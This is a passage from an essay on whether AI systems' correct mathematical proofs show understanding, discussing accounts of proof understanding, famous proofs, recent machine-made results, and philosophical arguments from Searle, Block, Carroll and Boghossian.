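On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and we can identify which parts of a proof a reader hasn't understood. For example, a reader may have reconstructed the odd case but not the even one. Hamami and Morris suggest measuring the degree of understanding by the share of the plan the reader has reconstructed, perhaps giving harder decisions more weight.

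They test the account on James McKay's 1959 proof about groups, which are, roughly, sets with a multiplication in which every element has an inverse. McKay proves that if a finite group has n elements and a prime p divides n, then the number of elements x with xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. He considers all strings of p elements whose product is 1. There are nᵖ⁻¹ of them, since the first p − 1 elements can be chosen freely and determine the last. Moving the first element of a string to the end gives another such string. Because p is prime, repeating this move sorts the strings into rings of p, except for those that repeat a single element, which correspond to the solutions of xᵖ = 1. Since p divides both the total number of strings and the number in rings, it also divides the number of solutions.

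The proof is easy to check, but checking it doesn't show why anyone would think of counting strings. The answer is in the case p = 2, which McKay's introduction includes. In a group's multiplication table, each row contains exactly one 1, so if the number of rows is even, so is the number of 1s. The 1s off the diagonal come in pairs, because ab = 1 implies ba = 1. The number of 1s on the diagonal, which is the number of solutions of x² = 1, is therefore even too. The strings and their rotations generalise this argument from pairs to p elements.

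Hamami and Morris attribute the reader's puzzlement to a failure to reproduce the first decision in the plan, and they say McKay's hint resolves it. This is a single example that they chose themselves, but it shows that their account can locate a failure of understanding precisely enough for a teacher to address it.

### Zagier's one sentence

In 1990 Don Zagier published a proof, one sentence long, that every prime of the form 4k + 1 is a sum of two squares. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, write it out more fully. Let p be such a prime, and let S be the set of all triples (x, y, z) of positive whole numbers with x² + 4yz = p. Define a rule f that turns each triple into another:

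- if x < y − z, it becomes (x + 2z, z, y − x − z);
- if y − z < x < 2y, it becomes (2y − x, y, x − y + z);
- if x > 2y, it becomes (x − 2y, x − y + z, y).

Applying f twice always leads back to the starting triple, so f sorts S into pairs, except for any triples it leaves unchanged. It leaves exactly one unchanged, (1, 1, k), so S has an odd number of members. A simpler rule, which swaps y and z, also sorts S into pairs except for any triples it leaves unchanged. Since S has an odd number of members, this rule must leave at least one triple unchanged. In that triple y = z, so p = x² + 4y² = x² + (2y)².

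For p = 13, the set S has three members: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The rule f leaves the first unchanged and exchanges the other two. The swap exchanges the first two and leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged, and this triple gives 13 = 3² + 2².

A patient teenager could verify all this. Yet Gupta and Pruthi cite a discussion among mathematicians who find the proof easy to verify but struggle to understand it. Nothing in the argument shows where f comes from or suggests those three cases.

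The example also shows that a reader can have some of the abilities on Avigad's list without having others. After one reading, many people could outline the proof (one pairing shows that the set has an odd number of elements, so the other pairing must leave something over) and name the single unchanged triple as the crucial fact, but they still couldn't motivate f. On the plan account, they have tracked the whole tree but cannot reproduce one of its decisions, the choice of f.

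Gupta and Pruthi use Zagier's proof to argue against a popular idea in AI research that a system understands something if it has a "world model", an internal representation that tracks the states of things and the rules by which they change. Applied to proofs, such a model would track which statements hold after each step. They argue that this amounts to verification and wouldn't explain why S was a natural set to choose. They add that they are criticising this definition of understanding and do not claim that AI models can't understand. Defenders of world models could count strategies and motives among the states, but Gupta and Pruthi reply that this would put the understanding into the model by hand.

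### Symptoms or the thing itself?

Some researchers in mathematics education treat what students can do as a sign of understanding rather than the understanding itself, much as a fever is a sign of infection. They distinguish procedural knowledge, the ability to carry out calculations, from conceptual knowledge, which is supposed to explain why some students can also handle unfamiliar problems.

Avigad replies that abilities have a structure, which can explain behaviour as well as describe it. For example, the ability to add large numbers depends on the abilities to add single digits and keep track of place value. He therefore places his account closer to theories of mental representation than to theories that mention only behaviour.

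That is a good answer to anyone who took his abilities for a list of test results, but it will not satisfy a critic who believes that two systems could share every ability, built up in the same way, while only one of them understood. That critic has to say what the other system lacks. A feeling of insight is one candidate, though people can have that feeling about a proof that turns out to be wrong. On either view, an examiner sees only particular performances, such as one outline or one answer to a challenge, and has to infer a general ability from them. This difficulty matters a great deal in testing models, because their training data may include the outline of a famous proof many times.

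A different objection is that the list is too broad. Hamami and Morris sort the eleven abilities into three groups. Five belong to planning, such as outlining the proof and motivating its steps, and two belong to verification. They attribute the other four, such as drawing a diagram or recasting the proof in other terms, to general mathematical skill, so someone who can't draw the diagram may still understand the proof.

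The plan account also has problems. It fits human proofs best, because a human author usually had a plan. Hamami and Morris acknowledge that some proofs come about by luck, and that a language model's proof presumably did not come from planning at all. (They wrote this before reasoning models, which often write out something that looks like a plan.) They suggest that in such cases the reader proceeds as if a rational planner had written the proof. But then the reader is constructing a plan, which may not resemble whatever produced the text. The reader can still understand the proof this way, but learns little about the machine from finding a sensible plan in its proof.

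The account also separates understanding a proof from understanding why its theorem is true, perhaps more than most people would like. A reader can reconstruct the whole tree for n² + 3n, and count as fully understanding that proof, without ever noticing that n² + 3n = n(n + 3). The factors differ by 3, so one of them is always even. This shorter argument seems to get closer to the reason the theorem is true.

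The two accounts are compatible, as Hamami and Morris stress. Theirs describes the process of coming to understand a proof, and Avigad's describes the resulting state. Someone who completes the process will have at least the planning abilities.

### The four-colour theorem and the point of proving things

Gamburd (2026) observes in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that, until recently, publishing a deep theorem announced the result, identified who had found it and showed that they understood it, all at once. Nobody needed to distinguish these functions because only someone who understood a deep theorem could produce one. A machine-made proof raises the separate questions of whether the system understands it, whether any reader does, and whether the mathematical community does.

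An early version of this problem arose in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring regions must differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations. Writing in 1994, the geometer William Thurston thought the controversy over the result reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about its correctness. He compared the case with beginners who program a computer to print the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they didn't really want the printout.

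Haken seems to have felt much the same about the details. Two years after the proof, he said that the computer could print all of it, perhaps on 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" As Gamburd points out, the strategy was human, and people agreed that the machine's share was tedious rather than deep. Mathematicians knew the upper part of the tree, and the computer handled very many cases at the bottom.

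Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) go further than Thurston. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, they argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. By this they mean that the proof serves the purposes that proofs serve in mathematics.

A correct proof is not sufficient, they say, for two reasons. It may establish something that no mathematician has any reason to care about. It also has to help mathematicians understand the structures they study, so a proof that no human can understand does not contribute to their work.

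Weatherall and Wolfson's case that correctness is not necessary rests largely on fruitful mistakes. Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895 launched algebraic topology, but it had so many errors that he wrote five supplements. One false claim, about how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere, led him to what became the Poincaré conjecture, and work on that conjecture led to the award of four Fields Medals. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that an incorrect proof justifies nothing by itself, but they argue that it is valuable for what it adds to the wider exploration of the subject.

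Supporters of the standard view, on which a good informal proof is one that could be turned into a formal proof, can accept most of this. They can say that correctness is what makes a proof a justification, and that understanding is a further benefit. Weatherall and Wolfson concede this but think the standard view reverses the relationship between formal and informal proof, because logicians designed formal systems to capture what mathematicians already accepted. They also observe that mathematicians almost never settle a dispute by formalising the argument. That was a fair description in February 2026, but by November mathematicians were accepting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had yet read, because Lean had verified it.

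Their claim about unintelligible proofs is too strong as it stands. They allow that merely knowing a theorem is true can help in proving other theorems. A certified proof that nobody understands also gives people a reason to stop looking for counterexamples. Such a proof contributes something to mathematics, though much less than mathematicians hope for.

### Reading the fluid-equation proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning its velocity becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the company used 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model. Gamburd says the agents took 88 hours.

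The proof came both in Lean and as a 166-page manuscript, so the obstacle to understanding it was not simply a lack of prose. When Gamburd wrote shortly afterwards, nobody had publicly said they had read all of it. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research.

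Machine involvement alone doesn't explain this. In August, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used AI in their work on singular fluid flows. Gamburd relates that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call, so he was able to outline the proof for someone else.

The unit-distance result from May is an even better comparison, since OpenAI's model found that proof by itself. Will Sawin, one of the outside mathematicians who examined it, received it on a Friday night or Saturday morning. According to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture*, he thought about it all weekend and by Monday had decided to write a paper improving on it. Sawin soon understood the proof, whether or not the model did, since adapting a proof to get a better result is about as good a sign of understanding as any on Avigad's list.

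Gamburd distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs that nobody could read in a lifetime. He puts the Navier–Stokes proof in the first group and expects examples of the second before long, because training rewards any proof the checker accepts, whether or not people can read it. He thinks the real turning point will be when mathematicians accept an unreadable proof and build on it, because they would then be relying on authority. He grants that mathematicians already rely on many results they haven't checked, but says any of them could in principle learn the arguments.

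Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that a clearer, equivalent proof may exist near the one the machine found. Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on what it means to understand a computer program, proposes a proof's length, given a shared library of definitions and theorems, as a rough measure of its comprehensibility. A machine that never introduces a useful definition will repeat itself and produce a long, obscure proof.

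The theorem on sums of two squares fits this suggestion well, since it takes one line once the norm is in the library. The much shorter rewrite of the Riemann hypothesis proof is another example of how far a proof can sometimes be compressed. But Zagier's proof is one sentence long and is still baffling. Shortening a proof can remove clutter that hides its plan, but it can also remove the plan itself, which the reader then has to find elsewhere.

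A community might understand a long proof even if none of its members understood all of it. Different people could reconstruct different branches, as long as someone knew how they fitted together. Large collaborations already depend on this, and Avigad holds that communities, too, can have mathematical abilities. Nobody can yet say how much of the Navier–Stokes proof will become common knowledge in this way.

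### Authors on video

Conferences have to set rules before philosophers agree on what it takes to understand a proof. STOC, a leading annual meeting in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI now makes it much easier for people to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their authors' names. The conference's list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, had 1,665 papers in November 2026, about twice as many as in earlier years.

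The committee wants at least one person to understand the proof and does not address whether the AI system understood anything. A video is decent evidence that an author can outline the argument and motivate its main steps. It is weaker evidence that the author can respond to challenges, the first ability on Avigad's list, because nobody can interrupt a recording and the author may be reading a script that a model wrote. Some theorists want a harder test for job candidates. Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of faculty has urged hiring committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's recent works and to examine how well the candidate understands them.

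## Arguments for and against inferring understanding from correct derivations

People often take a hard proof as a sign that whoever or whatever wrote it understands the subject. The argument behind this has several premises that usually go unstated:

1. The system produced a long, valid and new derivation.
2. Only understanding, retrieval of an existing derivation, search combined with checking, or luck could explain that.
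3. It was not retrieval.
4. It was not search with checking.
5. It was not luck.
6. So the system understands the subject.

The argument is valid because its premises rule out every explanation except understanding. Schools rely on a version of it when they set exams. The questions are unseen, which makes retrieval unlikely. Pupils have no answer book, so they can't guess and check, and there are enough questions that they are unlikely to succeed by luck. It is much less clear that a model produced its derivations under similar conditions.

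### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

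Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, and most of the rest prove something general. Some are very long, including a 199-page paper showing that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the full hypothesis superseded that result in November.

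Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, and in November Xena counted checkable code for about 45% of the papers. Those proofs are valid, although some certify a statement other than the paper's main theorem. Readers have to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error broke one argument and a construction that two other papers used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Fourteen more needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics.

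Hundreds of the derivations were long, and a large share of them were certainly valid. It is harder to show that a derivation is new.

### Was the proof already written down?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to several open Erdős problems. He later deleted the post, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. The model had found the solutions in published papers. A website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom listed the problems as open because he had not known of those papers. Such oversights were common. The site changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and Quanta Magazine notes that some had been solved years earlier.

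One way to exclude retrieval is to set problems whose solutions are not online. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2023), in *Large Language Models' Understanding of Math*, did this by asking GPT-4 to prove some very easy statements in Lean. GPT-4 failed to prove that no natural number has the square 27. (Any natural number is either at most 5, with a square of at most 25, or at least 6, with a square of at least 36.) When asked to prove that every natural number is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or greater than 6, it wrote code resembling a Lean manual's example about the seven days of the week. Yousefzadeh and Cao concluded that GPT-4 could reproduce and polish proofs it had seen but did not grasp the concepts.

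GPT-4 might have known why 27 is not a square and still been bad at Lean, so the failures are weaker evidence than they seem. They are also three years old. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten research problems from their own unpublished work, as Harvey (2026) describes in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that at least five of the model's attempts were probably correct, and that one attempt OpenAI had initially believed correct was wrong. The model could not have retrieved those five proofs from the web. However, people at OpenAI interacted with it manually during the attempts, so the conditions were looser than an exam's.

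The October results are stronger evidence, because the famous problems on the list had no existing proof to copy. A forgotten paper may still turn up for a few of the obscure problems, but that wouldn't explain the results as a whole.

### Retrieval in small pieces

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, proposes a subtler form of the retrieval explanation. His working hypothesis, he told Quanta Magazine, is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

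According to the hypothesis, a model encodes the vast number of worked examples in its training data so that similar ones lie close together. When it writes a chain of thought, it is adding text to its own input that makes a useful continuation more likely, much as a person might mumble related words to jog their memory, rather than narrating steps of reasoning. The model combines the fragments it retrieves into a plausible whole, which a person or another system can then verify. Kambhampati thinks models mostly don't learn the general procedure that the text seems to follow.

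This would explain why models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where training can reward any output that passes a check. It would also explain why some models still reach correct answers when researchers corrupt the written steps.

It is unclear how approximate retrieval can be before it becomes something else. Suppose a model has seen the Gaussian-integer proof about sums of two squares and adapts it to numbers of the form a² + 2b². Kambhampati could call that approximate retrieval, while Avigad would count it among the abilities that make up understanding. If the retrieved pieces can be as small as a single inference, then everyone's proofs consist of them, including those written by humans.

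Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of how much a new proof differs from the most similar material in the training data, and a prediction that success rates fall as this difference grows. Outsiders can't calculate the difference for the October proofs because OpenAI keeps the training data secret.

Mathematicians can still judge how new the ideas are, and their opinions differ from proof to proof. The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. That seems to support Kambhampati's view. But someone or something had to choose those two methods. If number theorists had 10,000 techniques, there would be about 50 million pairs of them, nearly all useless.

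The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture fits his view less well. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than standard methods guarantee is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). The code was neither of the two she might have expected, and she called it "alien craziness". It is hard to say what the model would have retrieved, even approximately, to produce it.

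### Generating and filtering

A system can also reach a proof by producing many candidates and throwing away the bad ones. In the simplest version, ordinary software outside the model runs it repeatedly and keeps whatever the proof checker Lean accepts. Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell both told Quanta Magazine that such software is one reason the best systems work. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses it.

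There is some evidence that this isn't how OpenAI got its results. The company told eWeek's readers and others that the model behind the unit-distance proof was a general-purpose one, not a system tailored to search through proof strategies. In August 2026 it released ten more results, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives the order of work: the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare manuscripts, and only then did it translate each argument into Lean. For October, Leech and colleagues think the modest computing cost rules out the swarm of 10,000 agents that had attacked the Navier–Stokes problem. (The zeta result is an exception, since OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure.)

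All of this is OpenAI's description of its own work. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) complains that outsiders don't know the procedure or the training, so they can't tell whether the system is a real step towards general intelligence or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" that would work only where a computer can check the answers.

A model can search for a derivation even within a single run. A long chain of thought can contain dozens of abandoned attempts, with the model checking its own work. Reinforcement learning is also a search with checking, but it happens during training, before the model is given the question.

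Search alone isn't enough to find a long proof, though. If a proof takes 50 steps and there are ten valid moves at each point, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. A checker such as Lean can reject invalid steps, but it can't identify which valid ones lead toward the proof. Finding the proof therefore requires some way to pick out promising moves. People would call this ability a feel for the subject if a mathematician had it.

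Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with a formula, and few people concluded that it understood chess. Similarly, an AI system that is good at searching for proofs may understand the mathematics or may only be using a well-tuned formula to choose its steps, and the finished proof looks the same in both cases.

### What nine per cent means

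Luck is the easiest explanation for correct derivations to dismiss, because nobody produces a 60-page proof by chance, let alone hundreds of them. A model could still benefit from a milder kind of luck, by happening to try the right lemma on one run in a hundred. A single published proof can't rule this out, but repeating the run would.

Results on 372 of about 4,000 problems give a success rate of 9.3%. The rate is nearer 6% if only the problems that OpenAI counts as fully solved are included. In August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems its model had failed on before the ten it announced. The October release did give a total, so Marcus is wrong that nothing is known about the failure rate.

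The low rate matters most for the proofs that Lean has not checked, because even a test that makes few mistakes can accept many bad proofs when most of the candidates are bad. If the model wrote a convincing but faulty proof for each of the roughly 3,630 problems on which it got nowhere, and the human or automated reviewer accepted 5% of them, about 180 false results would get through. Lean certificates remove this worry for the theorems they cover.

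A 9% success rate on these problems is much weaker evidence about understanding than 9% on an exam would be, because no mathematician had solved them when the model was asked. Someone can understand number theory very well and never solve a famous problem in it. The rate also depends on which problems are chosen, since easier ones would raise it. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%.

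How the model failed in the 3,630 cases would be better evidence of whether it understands. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) propose that a system understands a subject if its answers to questions about that subject score well on average (for example, 0.7 out of 1) and are almost never ridiculous (for example, less than one in a thousand). They allow "I don't know" as an answer, and it earns a high score on an open question such as whether P = NP. By their standard, a model that admitted it could not find a proof 3,630 times might still understand mathematics, but one that wrote 3,630 confident false proofs probably would not, even with the same 372 successes.

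### "Reasoning like a human would"

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees with people who attribute the proofs to some process short of reasoning. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he told Quanta Magazine, adding that people don't use Lean when they reason.

The remark about Lean shows at most that the model worked without an outside checker, not that its internal process resembled human thought. People who prove theorems remember similar proofs, try things, notice mistakes and start again, and sometimes they get lucky. If Bubeck is right that the model reasons as they do, then it also retrieves and searches, and the premises that it does neither are false. The conclusion might still be true, but the argument by elimination can't establish it.

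The list of four explanations is flawed because it treats understanding as an alternative to retrieval and search, although mathematicians use all three in their ordinary work. The list may also be incomplete, since a system could have a strong, general skill at finding proofs but lack much else that people mean by understanding, such as knowing which results matter.

Some mathematicians report roughly that combination. Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, says the models he uses in his research are useful but spend paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in passing. He has seen little sign that they can build a theory or decide which results a paper should be organised around. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper cites earlier work without discussing why that work can be used despite known impossibility results.

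Bad writing is poor evidence of bad thinking, in people as well as models, and training that rewards valid proofs does little to teach a model to explain them. When Moshkovitz asked Astra, a released OpenAI model, what one central component of the proof guaranteed, it assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. A model could evidently supply some of the missing explanation when asked.

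Solving hundreds of varied problems, most of them after one prompt, is good evidence that a system has a general ability to find proofs. Anyone who thinks understanding consists of abilities should count this ability as a substantial part of understanding. Opponents hold that no amount of it would be enough.

### The man in the room

A computer program operates on symbols according to their shape and position, and no set of such rules supplies knowledge of what the symbols mean. A language model producing a proof is a running program, so the proof is no evidence that the model knows what the proof means.

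The philosopher John Searle gave this argument its best-known form in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and Searle, who knows no Chinese, follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running the program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because he is already doing everything the computer would do.

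A correct derivation may not show understanding, because its validity doesn't depend on what the words mean. Lean's kernel can confirm millions of steps, yet nobody supposes that it knows what a prime number is. If people can check a proof without knowing what it is about, perhaps a machine can write one without knowing either.

The most common reply to Searle is that the whole system of man, rules and characters understands Chinese, and that he is only one part of it, like the processor in a computer. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, and that the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about what the other system understands. The two sides have no agreed way to settle this.

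Another reply puts the program in a robot, so that cameras and arms connect the characters to the things they stand for. Searle said that a camera would only send him more symbols. The reply is also less useful for mathematics, because cameras and arms can't detect numbers. Many philosophers think that mathematical words get much of their meaning from the inferences that connect them, and a system that handles those inferences well has at least that part of their meaning.

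Others object that the argument would also rule out understanding in brains, since each neuron only responds to signals and none understands Chinese. Searle agreed that brains understand, but credited them with causal powers that a program lacks. He compared running a program to simulating a storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. A simulated addition does produce the sum, however, so it is debatable whether proving is more like a storm or like arithmetic.

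Leyton-Brown and Shoham see no point in the dispute. If one person asserts that some extra ingredient is needed and another denies it, they write, "can we go have lunch now?" They follow the pragmatists in holding that a difference with no practical consequences is no difference, and they complain that sceptics use terms such as "semantics" without saying what would satisfy them.

Searle's argument doesn't depend on how good the answers are, so the October release can't refute it. For the same reason, a sceptic who relies on Searle can't cite a model's mistakes in support, because the argument would apply equally to a model that made none.

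### A table with every conversation in it

Searle left the contents of the rulebook vague. The philosopher Ned Block specified them in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time and store the list in a machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, but it only looks things up, so all the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

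A lookup table with a valid proof for every provable statement up to some length would produce perfect derivations, but few people would say that it understood them. Correct derivations can therefore come from understanding or from lookup, depending on how the system produces them.

Nobody could build Block's lookup table. If a text had only two sensible continuations at each of 1,000 points, the table would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew this but thought it irrelevant because he was challenging a definition. If someone defines intelligence or understanding as a capacity to give good answers, a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham define understanding this way, so to keep their definition they would have to say that Block's table understands.

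Evidence of understanding doesn't have to rule out physically impossible explanations, and no language model could be Block's table. The table's builders would also have needed to know the answers already, and nobody at OpenAI knew how to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. A real model has to compress what it learned into a far smaller space and produce proofs that were never stored. Block's case shows that how it does this matters, which is a reason to examine its internal mechanisms, but not a reason to expect them to be a table.

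### What the Tortoise wouldn't grant

Both philosophers assume that following a rule falls short of real reasoning. In 1895 the logician Lewis Carroll published a dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, that makes this assumption harder to defend. The dialogue uses an example from Euclid, but the inference from "12 is divisible by 4" and "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even" to "12 is even" works just as well.

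The Tortoise accepts both premises and asks why he must accept the conclusion. Achilles says that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, has Achilles write it down as a third premise, and asks why he must accept the conclusion given all three. Achilles needs a fourth premise, then a fifth, and never gets the Tortoise to accept the conclusion.

On the usual view, a rule of inference can't just be another premise, because at some point the reasoner has to apply it. Similarly, in Lean, a proof of "P implies Q" and a proof of P don't give a proof of Q until someone applies the first to the second.

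A model can add "this follows because every multiple of 4 is even" after each step, but that line is another statement, which the model may or may not use. This is a problem for anyone who would accept a longer written derivation as proof of understanding. It is equally a problem for sceptics, because people can't justify every inference with a further thought either, or they would never finish one. At some point they follow a rule without first consulting a reason for it, and if doing so excludes understanding, nobody understands anything.

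### Boghossian's condition

Inferring still seems to differ from merely having one thought after another. Someone who notices the rain and then remembers a dentist's appointment hasn't inferred the appointment from the rain. In *What Is Inference?* (2014), the philosopher Paul Boghossian argued that to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of that.

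A model could fail either part of the condition. It might write "12 is even" after the two premises only because such words usually come next, without registering that the premises support it. Or it might register the support but produce the conclusion through some other process, such as memory.

Whether a model could meet Boghossian's condition depends on what "taking" requires. If it requires conscious thought, the question becomes whether models are conscious, which derivations can't settle. If it requires only a certain sensitivity, researchers can look for it in a model's behaviour. A reasoner who takes the premises to support the conclusion should drop the conclusion when a premise is removed, and should reject a step that doesn't follow. Current models do this some of the time, as GPT-5.5's mixed record as a judge of proofs showed. Even a model that judged proofs perfectly might not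 use that ability when writing its own, so testing the "because" in the condition requires experiments that interfere with the steps or look inside the model.

It isn't clear that people meet the condition either. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a belief, it looks like the extra premise that Achilles wrote down, and the Tortoise can ask his question again. Boghossian saw this and preferred to explain taking as following a rule. But applying a general rule to a particular case seems to be an inference too, which brings the problem back, and he considered treating rule-following as basic, with no further explanation. In a reply to him, Crispin Wright rejected the condition and thought it enough for the thinker to accept the conclusion for the reason the premises give.

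The condition looks even more demanding when applied to small children. A three-year-old who finds no toy under one cup and reaches for the other seems to have inferred where it is, but probably has no notion of one claim supporting another. Adults have this notion but seldom use it. A mathematician adding 340 and 68 in the middle of a proof just writes 408, and nobody concludes that the mathematician has stopped reasoning.

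## Tests of understanding beyond a correct derivation

A teacher who suspects that a pupil has memorized a proof sets a different task, such as applying the theorem, proving it another way or explaining the key step. Avigad's list of abilities consists mostly of such tasks, and researchers have now tested language models on several of them. No result will persuade someone who agrees with Searle that a model understands. But the tests can show whether models that can write a valid derivation also have the other abilities, as people usually do.

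### Explaining a rhyme scheme and failing to rhyme

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The model then failed to find rhyming words for such a verse and, when asked about its attempt, correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just façades.

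Their argument starts from the reason exams work on people. There are only a few ways in which people actually misunderstand a concept. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. To make this precise, let an interpretation of a concept be a function f that labels each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let f* be the correct interpretation, and F the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which the following is true:

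if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers all the questions in S correctly must therefore have the right concept. But a model's interpretation may lie outside F, so it can agree with f* on every question in S and still be wrong elsewhere. This weakens any inference from exam results or correct derivations to a model's understanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, all released by early 2025, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept it defined correctly, a model then had to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The "potemkin rate" is the share of these tasks that the model got wrong, doubled for the yes-or-no classification questions so that guessing scores 1. The average rates were 0.55 for classifying and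 0.40 for both producing and editing. Before doubling, the error rate for classifying was 27.5%, the lowest of the three.

The study assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Many teachers would disagree, and Mancoridis and colleagues concede that we might not trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until we see the student apply it. They tried a stricter keystone that required correct classifications as well as the definition, and models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. But they did not give the test to a comparison group of people. They offer only examples of failures that they judge nobody who understood the concept would make.

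People would probably get some of the items wrong. For the items on biases, behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A reader could define the sunk cost fallacy perfectly and still disagree with an expert about whether a particular post commits it. The study shows that when these models defined a concept well, that was poor evidence that they could use it well. Without human scores, it can't show that their pattern of errors differs from people's.

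A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged it in a fresh conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself about a third of the time. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. Yet in the main test, DeepSeek-R1 had failed at editing as often as any model. Either it consistently misunderstood some concepts, as people tend to do when they are wrong, or it disagreed with the graders.

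### A thousand moves without a slip

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, then moves the n − 1 on top of it. This simple recipe takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. Someone who understands the recipe can, with enough patience, apply it to any number of discs.

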